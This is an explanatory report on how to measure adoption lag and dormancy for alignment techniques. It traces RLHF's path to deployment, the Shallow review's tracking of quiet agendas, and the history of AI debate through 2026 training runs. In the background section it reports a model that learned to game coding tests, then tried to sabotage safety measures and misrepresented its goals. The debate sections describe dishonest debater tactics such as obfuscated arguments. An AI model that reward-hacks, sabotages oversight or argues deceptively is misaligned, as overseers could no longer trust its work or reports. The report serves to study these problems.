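# Alignment techniques that went dormant and returned, and how to count them in estimates of adoption lag

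## How the delay from proposal to deployment is measured

AI alignment is research aimed at making AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Much of this research produces techniques, which are specified methods for training, testing or overseeing an AI system. A technique is distinct from the problem it addresses. For example, one technique for the problem of stopping a model from deceiving its users is to have a second model read the first one's written reasoning for signs of deception.

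The delay between the first description of a technique and its use in a commercial model, usually called the adoption lag, can last years, and some techniques nearly disappear from research in the meantime. Four that faded and later returned are debate (two AI systems argue before a judge), process supervision (feedback on each step of a model's work, not only on the result), reasoning monitoring (reading a model's written reasoning to detect misbehaviour) and side-effect avoidance (discouraging an agent from making changes its task does not require). Whether a technique counts as dormant depends on how dormancy is defined, and the measured lag can change by years depending on which dates are used.

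### Some machine-learning background

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers build one in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text. In post-training, developers adjust it to follow instructions, refuse some requests and work through hard problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by a team of more than 30 people, found that improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training.

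Much of post-training relies on reinforcement learning, in which an agent observes its situation, takes an action, and receives a number called a reward. Over many attempts, it learns to act in ways that bring more reward. In games the score can serve as the reward, but for most things people want from an AI system, nobody can write the reward as a formula.

Learning from human feedback gets around this. In the version that *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) sets out, a person watches two short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the one closer to the intended goal. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices. The usual assumption is that if the reward model assigns clip A a total reward of $R(A)$ and clip B a total of $R(B)$, the person prefers A with probability

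$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

Equal totals give even odds, and a one-unit lead gives A about a 73% chance. Training adjusts the reward model until its predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The agent then learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward model's output as its reward. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). With a language model, the choices are between alternative answers to the same request instead of between clips.

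A language model can replace the person who compares answers. Developers give this model, called the judge, written principles to follow, and its comparisons determine the reward. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of how companies document their alignment work, describes a growing reliance on such model-generated data. It also describes the rise of reasoning models, which learn to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

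Any reward can have flaws, and a capable learner tends to find them. Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task, for instance by making a program pass its tests without making it work. Learning to do this can also affect a model's other behaviour. ARI, a US policy group, describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model learned to game real coding environments from the company's own training, then tried to sabotage safety measures and misrepresented its goals.

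### Two dates and a rule

A lag is one date subtracted from another, plus a rule for which events supply the dates. Each part can move.

The proposal date is the date of the first public text that specifies the technique well enough for someone else to try it. Someone may suggest an idea in a talk or a speculative paragraph long before anyone works out how to do it, and a lag counted from that suggestion would include years when there was nothing to adopt. First suggestions are also hard to find, since almost any idea has some precursor.

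Several events could mark the end of the delay. If a laboratory experiment counted as adoption, many lags would be zero, because the paper that proposes a technique often reports an experiment with it. Public release is a much firmer marker, but it misses models that do real work inside a company first. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long-running tasks. Staff saw failures that the existing tests had not caught, paused access, and added monitoring of the model's whole course of action before restoring limited access. Counting only released products would leave out that monitoring, although it was overseeing a working system.

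Adoption means documented use of a technique to train or oversee models that a frontier developer has released or deployed internally. Research experiments do not count. The lag is the time from the proposal date to the first adoption by any frontier developer.

Dating a real case also requires deciding how much a technique can change between proposal and deployment and still count as the same technique.

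### Human feedback under two adoption rules

RLHF is the obvious case to try, since its success is undisputed and its history is unusually well recorded. Christiano, Leike and colleagues published the method in June 2017 in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots without access to the true reward, using human feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions. They taught some new behaviours with about an hour of a person's time.

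Commercial deployment came later. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (27 January 2022), OpenAI announced that its InstructGPT models had become the default on its API, the service through which customers' software calls its models. Fortune (2022) reported the change the same day. An earlier version of InstructGPT had been available since January 2021. OpenAI called the change the first application of its alignment research to its product, and described the method in three steps: train the language model on human-written demonstrations, train a reward model on human comparisons of outputs, then fine-tune the language model against that reward model.

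By that account, the lag is four years and seven months. But according to a footnote to the announcement, the models on the API used "a similar but slightly different training method". In *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, Scale AI, which supplied the human feedback, clarifies the difference. The model davinci-002 came from supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned to imitate human-written demonstrations and model outputs that had scored well. That step used no reinforcement learning. The next model, davinci-003, released on 28 November 2022, was trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model. So was ChatGPT, which came out the same week and whose training OpenAI (2022) described in similar terms.

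| Event taken as adoption | Date | Lag from June 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment in the original paper | June 2017 | none |
| Early InstructGPT version available | January 2021 | 3 years 7 months |
| InstructGPT becomes the API default | January 2022 | 4 years 7 months |
| davinci-003, trained by reinforcement learning | November 2022 | 5 years 5 months |

The last two rows correspond to two reasonable rules for dating deployment. Under a loose rule, any frontier product whose training draws on human ratings of model outputs counts, which gives January 2022. Under a strict rule, the product must use the method as specified, including the reward model and reinforcement learning, which gives November 2022. The ten-month difference is about 15% of the longer lag.

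The strict rule fits the definition of a technique better. Imitating outputs that people liked is a different method from RLHF, even if both use the same human feedback, so measuring from the proposal of one to the deployment of the other doesn't show how long either took to be adopted. Someone who only wants to know when human judgement began to shape commercial models could reasonably prefer the earlier date.

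The strict rule can mislead because developers keep changing their recipes. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026), a comparison of published training methods, shows that Meta's Llama 2, released in July 2023, went through several rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Llama 3, a year later, used a reward model only to filter candidate answers, followed by an algorithm that learns directly from preference pairs. Under the strict rule, Meta adopted RLHF in 2023 and dropped it in 2024, even though it trained its models on human preferences throughout. The measured lag also depends on which developer's adoption is counted. Meta's own lag, measured to Llama 2, was six years and one month.

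The starting date is no more certain. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) presents the 2017 work as an extension of earlier preference-based methods to deep neural networks, so counting from the first appearance of the idea would lengthen the lag. A narrower definition of the technique would shorten it. The 2017 experiments involved no language models, and OpenAI researchers published work on summarising text with human feedback in 2020. If the technique is "RLHF for language models", the strict lag falls to between two and three years, depending on which early text is counted as the first. June 2017 is still the better starting date, because the learning procedure was already complete and later work changed the system it trained.

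### Why planners want the number

People who fund or choose safety research have to match it to a guess about when dangerous systems will arrive. A technique that needs eight years to reach frontier models is of little use if those systems are two years away. In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, the research group Forethought judges that efforts to prevent an AI takeover probably have the most leverage if fully automated AI research is two to ten years off. Within that range, it favours direct work for shorter timelines and funding for longer ones. Adoption lags of two and eight years both fit within the range, but would justify quite different projects.

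In the forum post *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (2022), the alignment researcher johnswentworth claimed that at any given time, it would take at most about 18 months, and probably under six, to implement the current best idea, run some basic tests and deploy it. He concluded that unless a rapid takeoff in AI capability is closer than that, researchers should spend their time on better foundations and better ideas, whether takeoff is ten years away or a hundred.

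He based the estimate on a rule of thumb about software. He told a commenter that complicated engineering projects take around that long, and that when they overrun it is because the engineers hit an unsolved research problem or because management failed. This covers only the last part of a lag, after an idea exists, works in principle and has been recognised as the best one available. It leaves out the years in which a proposal competes for attention or models are not yet good enough to use it on. RLHF's lag was 65 months, so an 18-month final stretch leaves almost four years unexplained.

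Even his estimate for the final stretch looks a little optimistic for RLHF. Customers were using an early version of InstructGPT in January 2021, but OpenAI didn't release a product trained by the full method until 22 months later, and that doesn't count any earlier preparation. This is weak evidence against his estimate, because he was estimating what a competent team could do, while OpenAI had no deadline and already had a simpler method that pleased customers.

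The length of the delay matters to the argument. When a commenter asked what would follow if deployment took five years, johnswentworth replied that he would then care about uncertainty over takeoff on that scale, though still hardly about the difference between 30 years and 100. Another commenter, jacob_cannell, pointed out that people had worked out the basic principles of aerodynamics decades before the Wright brothers' experiments. If AI followed that pattern and transformative systems were less than ten years off, most of the key theory would already exist, and new theoretical work would come too late to affect them. The two are discussing different parts of the same delay, so an estimate of one part cannot settle a dispute about the other.

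RLHF may also have spread faster than most alignment techniques would. OpenAI reported that its labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and that the extra training used less than 2% of the compute and data of pre-training. Companies have commercial reasons to adopt a technique that needs little extra training and that customers like. OpenAI remarked that techniques are less likely to be used if they make models worse at tasks people care about, and it worked to reduce such losses by mixing some of GPT-3's original training data back in. Techniques that mainly add cost or restrain a model would plausibly take longer to be adopted.

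### What outsiders can see

The definition of adoption requires documented use, and documentation has become scarce. Chalkidis looked for answers to ten questions in the public papers, technical reports and model cards for six model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen). The questions included who chose the objectives, how the company recruited its human raters and how it used their judgements in training. Chalkidis graded each answer from 0 (no information) to 4 (a complete account). Only early GPT, Claude and Llama projects, from 2022 and 2023, received high grades. After that, disclosure "substantially declined or stopped".

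For InstructGPT, OpenAI disclosed that it used 40 contractors, how it screened them, what instructions it gave them and roughly how many prompts it used in training. But Chalkidis found no further information on most of these points for GPT-4 and its successors. The latest GPT and Claude documents in the survey do not explain how the companies use human feedback in training, or whether they still do.

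Chalkidis does not rule out trade secrecy but gives more weight to other causes: attention has moved to reasoning and new capabilities, there may be little new to report about human feedback, and model-generated data have replaced much of it. The survey covers only values and preference data, not the full range of alignment techniques, so a company could score badly and still publish much about how it monitors its models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, though such frameworks describe plans for managing risk and need not cover how a model was trained.

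Research papers fill only part of the gap. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), which catalogued safety papers from three leading developers, warns that companies may hold back their safety research, partly because some of it also makes systems more capable. Recipes are easier to find for open-weight models, which make up most of the recent examples that Lambert and Timbers chart. The visible record may therefore reflect the practices of open developers better than those of the companies with the strongest closed models.

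Dating deployment from a company's first public mention of a technique makes measured lags too long. If a company uses a technique for a year before mentioning it, the measured lag is a year too long. If it never mentions the technique, the case looks like non-adoption and is counted among the unfinished cases, for which observers know only how long the wait has lasted so far.

No published dataset appears to record when alignment techniques were proposed and adopted, and the closest ones measure other things. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,178 safety and reliability papers from companies and universities, which shows what each group studies but not what developers put into use. Two other papers measure how long academics take to catch up with developers' models, whereas adoption lag is the time published research takes to reach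 those models. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) found that the models in published comparative evaluations had a median age of 15.6 months at publication. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimated that the median paper's model was about 10 points behind the frontier on an index of AI capability. The index had been rising by about 12.5 points a year, so the gap was equivalent to nearly ten months.

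## When a technique counts as dormant

A technique is dormant during a stretch with little or no public work on it. Applying that definition requires deciding how long the stretch must last, how little work qualifies, and whose work counts. Possible signs of dormancy are that researchers stop publishing on the technique, citations to it fall, its funding ends, its team breaks up, or people who survey the field label it inactive. These signs often conflict, and any of them can appear while a company is still working on the technique privately.

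The most useful public record of quiet projects is the Shallow review, a yearly catalogue of technical AI safety research that first appeared in 2023. The later editions are *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) and Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025). The compilers sort the field into research agendas. An agenda can be a single method, a broad aim or one group's programme.

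### Papers and citations

A gap in publication is the most direct sign that a technique is dormant, but whether there is a gap depends on what counts as a publication. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* counts only papers, so it misses research that companies share in other forms. According to Arb Research, OpenAI now puts a large amount of its public safety work into its system cards, the 60-page documents that accompany its models.

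Search methods can also create gaps. Some academics write "steerability" where others write "alignment", so a search for one term misses papers that use only the other. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* left out relevant papers in its first version because of a coding error, later corrected.

Other work leaves no public trace. The same paper mentions commercial reasons for holding research back, worry about what foreign governments would do with the results, and reluctance to write a paper. Secrecy also varies by subject. Companies risk little by publishing on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain the computations inside a model, but publishing some research on defending models would help attackers get around the defences. Two years without publications are therefore weaker evidence that work has stopped on a defence than on an interpretability method.

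Citations are a poorer guide, because researchers go on citing an old proposal as history after everyone has stopped working on it, and internal company work produces no citations. Using a technique's share of citations adds another problem, because the field is growing. Arb Research estimates the growth at around 20% a year. If total citations grow at the same rate, a technique that gets the same number every year loses about 42% of its share in three years ($1 - 1/1.2^3$), even if as many people are working on it as before.

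### Funding and teams

Funding is a limited guide to whether a technique is dormant, even though grants have dates and amounts. The end of a grant may show that a small non-profit project is in trouble, but it cannot show whether a large company is using a technique. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* includes figures for publicly announced funding, but these were hard to compile. For assistance games, in which an AI system learns what a person wants while helping them, it gives a figure of "more than $1,500" for 2023 and 2024, next to an estimate of at least ten full-time researchers. Cadenza, a three-person group working on detecting dishonesty in models, published without outside funding. Companies rarely break out their safety spending, and the entry for Anthropic gives $4 billion, "safety fraction unknown". The 2025 edition dropped funding figures.

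The end of a team is easier to date, but researchers take their methods with them when they leave. The 2024 edition lists David Krueger's laboratory in Cambridge among inactive projects and his laboratory at Mila, a research institute in Montreal, among active ones. The Cambridge entry therefore records a move, not the end of the research.

### Labels from surveyors

Surveyors can weigh all these signs together and ask people what they are doing. The Shallow review's treatment of quiet work became more careful over three editions. In 2023 the compilers included an agenda if they had heard of it and at least one person had recently worked on it. For 2024 they started from that list, moved agendas with no public outputs that year into a separate list, and put those they knew were inactive into a "Graveyard".

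The 2025 edition covers work from 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025. It keeps both the Graveyard and the silent list, which the compilers retitled "Orgs without public outputs this year" and whose entries they described as "active otherwise". According to the edition's *Methodology* page, for most of the silent and inactive agendas, the compilers also asked the people involved whether they had missed anything. They need some knowledge that work has ended to put an entry in the Graveyard, but can put one on the silent list after finding nothing for a year.

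The compilers could easily miss something, since they spent only about an hour on each entry in 2024 and two in 2025. Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain produces social instincts and whether AI systems could have something similar, commented that the 2024 edition had left out his agenda, which the 2023 edition had included. He had been working on it all along, and the compilers restored the entry. Entries can also contain false details. A reader who knew the work of AE Studio, a consultancy that does alignment research, reported that the 2025 edition had given three of the studio's outputs invented titles and cited a critique that did not exist. AE Studio had real outputs that year, so its status did not change, but a similar mistake could make an abandoned agenda look active.

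Search effort also changed from year to year. The review had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. If links had grown with the field, at 20% a year, there would have been about 360 in 2025. Most of the increase probably came from more thorough searching, as the compilers partly acknowledge. An agenda that reappears in 2025 after a year's absence from the review may therefore have been active throughout.

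### What became of the listed entries

Many entries on these lists are organisations or teams. The table tracks several of them, using Arb Research's fuller lists and the output counts in *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*.

| Entry | Label | Kind of thing | Related work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Externalised reasoning oversight, Anthropic | Silent in 2024 | Technique | 17 outputs in 2025 under "chain of thought monitoring" |
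| Tensor Programs, xAI | Silent in 2024 | Mathematical theory of neural networks | No outputs listed for xAI in 2025 |
| Agent foundations, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Graveyard in 2024 | Research team | 10 outputs on agent foundations in 2025 |
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | Graveyard in 2024 | Organisation | Closed in 2024 |
| Pr(Ai)²R | Silent in 2025 | Research group | 3 outputs in 2025 on causal abstraction, its method |
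| Question-answer counterfactual intervals (QACI) | Silent in 2025 | Proposal for specifying an AI system's goal | Active in 2024, no heading of its own in 2025 |
| Cognitive Software, Conjecture | Silent in 2025 | Company's research programme | Active in 2024, no heading of its own in 2025 |

Of these, QACI looks most like a technique that has stopped. It depended on a small group, and the 2025 edition has no obvious successor to it. Conjecture is harder to judge, because a company can keep developing software without publishing anything about safety. Pr(Ai)²R is a clearer case of a group going quiet while its method continued. Its method was causal abstraction, which tests whether a neural network internally carries out a simpler, understandable procedure. Others published on the method in 2025, and Atticus Geiger, who is listed in the 2024 edition as the group's researcher, co-authored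 interpretability papers that appear elsewhere in the 2025 edition.

The 2025 Graveyard is just as mixed. It lists "half" of Meta's research laboratory FAIR, a proposal called Adversarially Robust Augmentation and Distillation, and the "science of evals", an effort to make tests of AI models more rigorous. The compilers added "but see" and a pointer to further work to the last entry. A count of dead techniques based directly on such a list would mostly measure closures and reorganisations.

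### A dissolved team and a surviving agenda

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* calls an agenda "an odd unit" because it can be larger than one team and researchers often work on several agendas. Readers ran into this problem when they discussed OpenAI's Superalignment team. OpenAI formed the team in 2023 to build an AI system that could do alignment research at roughly human level, and dissolved it in May 2024.

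The Graveyard entry referred only to the team's name, and one reader asked whether the team itself had gone too. A compiler replied that a different group was continuing the work, though with meaningful overlap in people. The reader doubted this because press coverage had described a complete dissolution, the leaders Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike had left, and Leike had complained that OpenAI was not providing the computing power it had promised. The reader had also seen no new work from OpenAI on building an automated alignment researcher. The compiler thought OpenAI's Alignment Science group was continuing relevant work, but said the main point was that the agenda was alive elsewhere, even though the team had gone. The reader agreed that the agenda was "still very much alive".

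They agreed so quickly because they had been discussing different things. The reader was asking about a team and its employer, while the compiler was talking about an aim that many people shared. The situation a year later was consistent with their agreement. Arb Research found "no named successor to Superalignment" at OpenAI, while Leike was leading a team called Scalable Alignment at Anthropic.

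Researchers can also keep pursuing an aim after dropping every method they first tried, so a surviving agenda does not show that a particular technique survived. One technique associated with the team was weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one, as a stand-in for humans supervising systems more capable than themselves. The 2025 edition lists four outputs on it, so by the test of published work the technique was active after its original team had broken up. Dormancy should be judged for each technique because adoption lags are measured that way.

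### Where companies published little

Counts of papers by area have a similar weakness. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were on better use of human feedback, 19 on mechanistic interpretability, 10 on robustness (how models behave on unusual or hostile inputs) and 9 on safety evaluations.

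The other seven areas had 11 papers between them. Power-seeking and honesty had three each. Two papers dealt with unlearning, which removes dangerous knowledge from a model, and two with systems that are safe by design. One dealt with model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the result. The researchers found none on safety among interacting AI systems or on controlling models that a developer does not trust.

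An area with no recorded work may be new rather than abandoned. The earlier count for research on controlling untrusted models was zero because that research was only getting started in 2024, mainly at the non-profit Redwood Research. About a year later, the 2025 Shallow review listed 22 outputs on it and named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among those doing the work.

A dormant technique can also go unnoticed in an active research area. The human feedback category includes both debate and RLHF, which companies were already using in their products. The total of 31 papers doesn't show how many were about debate. Only a search for the technique itself can establish whether researchers were working on it.

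### A 24-month rule

In the case histories, a technique is dormant if nobody publishes a substantive output on it for at least 24 months. A substantive output is a public text in any format that tests the technique, develops it, analyses how well it would work, or documents a developer's use of it. Surveys, passing citations and statements of intent do not count. Work by any group and under any name counts if the procedure is recognisably the same. The dormant period starts with the last output before the gap and ends with the next one, which marks the revival.

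Under the "little or no" work rule, one serious paper a year keeps a technique from counting as dormant, even if almost everyone has lost interest. Some techniques that people remember as stalled therefore do not qualify. A looser rule would include them, but someone would then have to decide how many papers a neglected technique ought to have had. Secret work would go uncounted, so the rule can establish only that a technique was publicly dormant.

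Shorter gaps often arise by chance. If papers on a subject appear independently and at a steady rate, and $n$ of them appeared in the 31 months that the company count covers, the probability of finding none in a period of $m$ months is

$$P(\text{none}) = e^{-nm/31}$$

Applied to the company papers, this gives the following results.

| Area | Papers in 31 months | No papers in 12 months | In 24 months | In 36 months |
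|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model organisms | 1 | 68% | 46% | 31% |
| Unlearning | 2 | 46% | 21% | 10% |
| Honesty | 3 | 31% | 10% | 3% |
| Robustness | 10 | 2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

These figures are rough, since a count of one or two is a poor estimate of the true rate. Including universities and non-profits would raise the rates and make chance gaps rarer. But a single technique usually has fewer papers than a whole area, which makes chance gaps more common.

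A 12-month threshold would match the yearly schedule of the Shallow review and produce many more dormant periods and revivals, but many of the dormant periods would be ordinary pauses between papers. With a 36-month threshold, nearly every gap in a moderately active subject would reflect a real loss of interest, but the rule would miss shorter interruptions and take longer to identify dormancy. In December 2026, a technique could be classified as currently dormant only if its last output had appeared by December 2023.

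Whether QACI counts as dormant depends on the rule used. It had a listed output in 2024 but none in the 12 months to 30 November 2025, so by that date it had gone 12 to 23 months without one. That makes it dormant under the shortest rule. Under the 24-month rule its status was still open, and settling it would require a search for anything published since.

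## Debate between AI systems, from 2018 to the training runs of 2026

Debate has a much fuller publication record than QACI, so the 24-month rule gives a clearer result for it. Debate is a way to train an AI system on questions that its supervisors cannot answer. Two copies of a model argue before a judge, either a person or a weaker model, and the copy that persuades the judge earns the reward. OpenAI researchers proposed it in 2018. Two years later, some of them found a weakness they could not fix. Early tests with human readers also failed, and for a while few people published on debate. By 2026, Google DeepMind was training a Gemini model this way in experiments.

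### The game

People can train a model by rating its answers as long as they can tell good answers from bad ones. For harder questions, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game with five steps:

1. Two agents see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.
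5. One agent's gain is the other's loss, which makes the game zero-sum.

The model learns by playing against itself, much as AlphaZero learned Go. The argument that follows each answer is meant to make the reward more accurate during training, so developers can skip it afterward and keep only the answer.

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues illustrate the idea with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after Alice's reply would have wrongly chosen Alaska.

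The debaters do not list every argument for vacationing in Alaska or Bali. They follow one line of argument, and a debater who exposes a single decisive flaw in the other's case wins. This gives an honest debater an advantage, because a liar has to defend every part of a false story and can lose on any one of them. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that whether this advantage is large enough in practice is an empirical question.

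### What a simple judge could check

They supported the claim with an analogy from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. Replace the human judge with a fast program $H$ that can do only simple checks. Alone, it can answer only the questions it can work out for itself. If an agent shows it a proposed solution $x$, it can also handle questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as a completed sudoku. Now let a second agent reply with an objection $y$. The first agent wins on question $q$ if it has a solution that survives every possible objection:

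$$\exists x\ \forall y:\ H(q, x, y) = 1$$

Each further round extends the range of questions debate can settle. If the number of rounds can grow with the size of the question, debate with perfect play can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

For example, suppose the question is how many primes there are below a trillion. Alice gives a total for the whole range and one for each half. If her total for the whole range is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob picks again, and after about 40 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to add some figures and check whether that number is prime.

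To say which half is wrong, Bob has to know the right count himself. He can know it because the theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. The weakness that OpenAI later found came from dropping that assumption.

### An experiment with pixels

The 2018 paper included one experiment, on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that could recognise a digit from a few random pixels, though not very well. The debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing a pixel to the judge.

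| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Debate, liar free to change its claim | Debate, liar names a digit in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Debate helped in every case, but more than half of the gain in the four-pixel game depended on making the liar commit to a digit. When the liar succeeded, it was usually by claiming that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Debaters could reveal only pixels with ink on them, so an honest debater could not win by pointing to a blank spot where an 8 would have a line.

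A search program, rather than trained models, played both debaters, choosing each pixel after simulating 10,000 continuations of the game. This tested whether honesty wins when both sides play well, but not whether training would lead models to play honestly.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Theoretical work continued with *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), which also describes how Kovařík had used debate to train an image classifier. Meanwhile, OpenAI tried debate with people as debaters and judges, and Barnes, Christiano and colleagues described early results in *Writeup* (2020).

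Dishonest debaters soon found ways to cheat, such as giving vague answers and later claiming to have meant whatever suited them. The researchers countered with a rule called cross-examination. The game saves a copy of a debater each time it makes a statement, and the opponent can question that copy later. The copy has no record of what was said after that point, so a debater who shifts the meaning of a claim is likely to contradict the copy's answers.

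One form of cheating, the obfuscated argument, had no such remedy. Barnes and Christiano described it in *Debate update* in December 2020 as a long argument that contains a fatal error, though neither debater knows where. Their simplest example is the question of whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number used as a code-breaking challenge, has any prime factors. It does, and an honest debater can show this with a standard test. A dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without finding a factor, which nobody has done.

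The honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere in the dishonest argument, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof. A judge who checks steps at random will find nearly all of them correct in both arguments. If one step in 1,000 is flawed, a judge who checks 20 has a 2% chance of finding it.

Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would fool a judge, who could see that factoring is much harder than running the test. But they could build less obvious versions for every physics question they were studying. The method is to keep adding plausible supporting claims that would each have about an even chance of being true if the main answer were wrong. After enough of them, the debater has several false claims to build on but does not know which ones are false.

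This greatly reduced what debate could be expected to achieve. The original hope was that debaters could establish the truth of an argument too large for anyone to write out by exploring small parts of it. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the honest debater has limited computing power, a judge can trust essentially only what that debater has the resources to verify. They pointed out that experts are often rightly confident in answers they could not prove to a layperson step by step. They became more interested in whether supervisors could trust what models learn from data without needing a debate to prove each answer.

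In two experiments in 2022, Parrish and colleagues had people write short arguments for competing answers to hard questions about long reading passages. Other people read the arguments and chose an answer. Neither one turn of argument nor two significantly improved the readers' accuracy.

### Debate against a single adviser

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (November 2023) tested debate under more favorable conditions. The researchers hired about half of New York University's debate team, according to Michael's *Empirical Progress on Debate* (2024). The debaters had read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and could show the judge verified quotations from it. The judge, who had not read the story, had to choose between two answers.

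*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) also introduced consultancy, the comparison that most later studies use. In consultancy, one expert argues for an answer that is right half the time, and the judge decides whether to believe it. This stands in for ordinary human feedback, where a model presents its answer with nobody to contradict it. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy.

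Khan and colleagues repeated the design with language models as debaters in 2024. Model judges reached 76% accuracy and human judges 88%, against 48% and 60% without help. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. But Michael notes that the model judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time, and a judge who always believes the consultant will be right only as often as the consultant, which is half the time. Michael's group later trained a judge that was harder to fool and fine-tuned a Llama model to debate. Debate was still the only arrangement in which stronger debaters made the judge significantly more accurate.

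These studies all gave the debaters information that the judge lacked, which makes debate partly a way of finding the right quotation. A judge supervising a more capable system may have all the relevant facts but fail to follow the reasoning. Google DeepMind's *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) therefore also tested tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters, using weaker models to judge stronger ones. On these tasks, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

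Anthropic had begun training debaters by then. Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes research there that built on the 2018 proposal. Bowman's *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (2023) presents debate between AI systems, with a human moderator, as the team's main approach to factual questions that people could not answer by themselves. Debaters in the 2018 game chose their own sides, but in Radhakrishnan's experiments each debater was assigned one, so half had to defend a wrong answer.

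### Theoretical answers to obfuscation

In 2023, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras revisited the assumption of unlimited computing power in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. They designed games in which an honest debater needs only a manageable amount of computation and a dishonest one gains nothing from having exponentially more. But the honest debater must still be able to produce reasoning that a person could check step by step, which may be far longer than the reasoning the model used.

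The natural way around this is to break a problem into smaller ones and debate only some of them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains that such debates are vulnerable to obfuscated arguments, because a dishonest debater can, with little effort, give its opponent a problem that is too hard to solve.

In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a solution called prover-estimator debate. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true and never has to identify which one is false. The prover then has to show that one of these estimates is wrong. In the RSA-2048 example, the estimator could give each half of the dishonest argument a 50% chance of being true. The dishonest prover can't locate the factors either, so it can't tell which estimate to attack.

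*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) summarises the guarantee that an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as a dishonest one, provided the argument is stable, meaning roughly that small errors in the estimates do not overturn the conclusion. This condition excludes fragile arguments, in which one mistaken step invalidates the whole argument. Barnes and Christiano had warned that honest arguments are often fragile.

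By late 2026 researchers were working on stronger guarantees. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers a protocol in which honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. Others questioned how much the guarantees cover. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* notes that two honest debaters who follow all the rules can still disclose information they should have kept private. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that theorists should study learning as well as checking, because a judge may be able to confirm an answer from a model that already knows how to find it, even if the judge's rewards could not have taught the model to do so.

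The 2026 training experiments used much simpler games, with no system of subclaims and probabilities. The proofs therefore do not apply to these experiments, and the results provide little evidence about whether the new protocols would work in practice.

### Google DeepMind's training runs

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) gave the first evidence that training with debate reduces reward hacking. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played two roles. As the solver, it wrote a solution to a competition-style maths problem, and as the critic, it argued that the solution was wrong. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was the judge and voted eight times on whether the solver's final answer was correct. If six of the eight votes went to the solver, it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

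The judge did not learn during training, while the solver soon became better than the judge at the problems. This mimics how a company might use its previous model to train the next one. For comparison, the researchers trained one solver with the same judge but no critic, and another on the true answers.

| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Model judge alone | 72.6% |
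| Model judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the difference between the two comparison runs:

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} \approx 0.45$$

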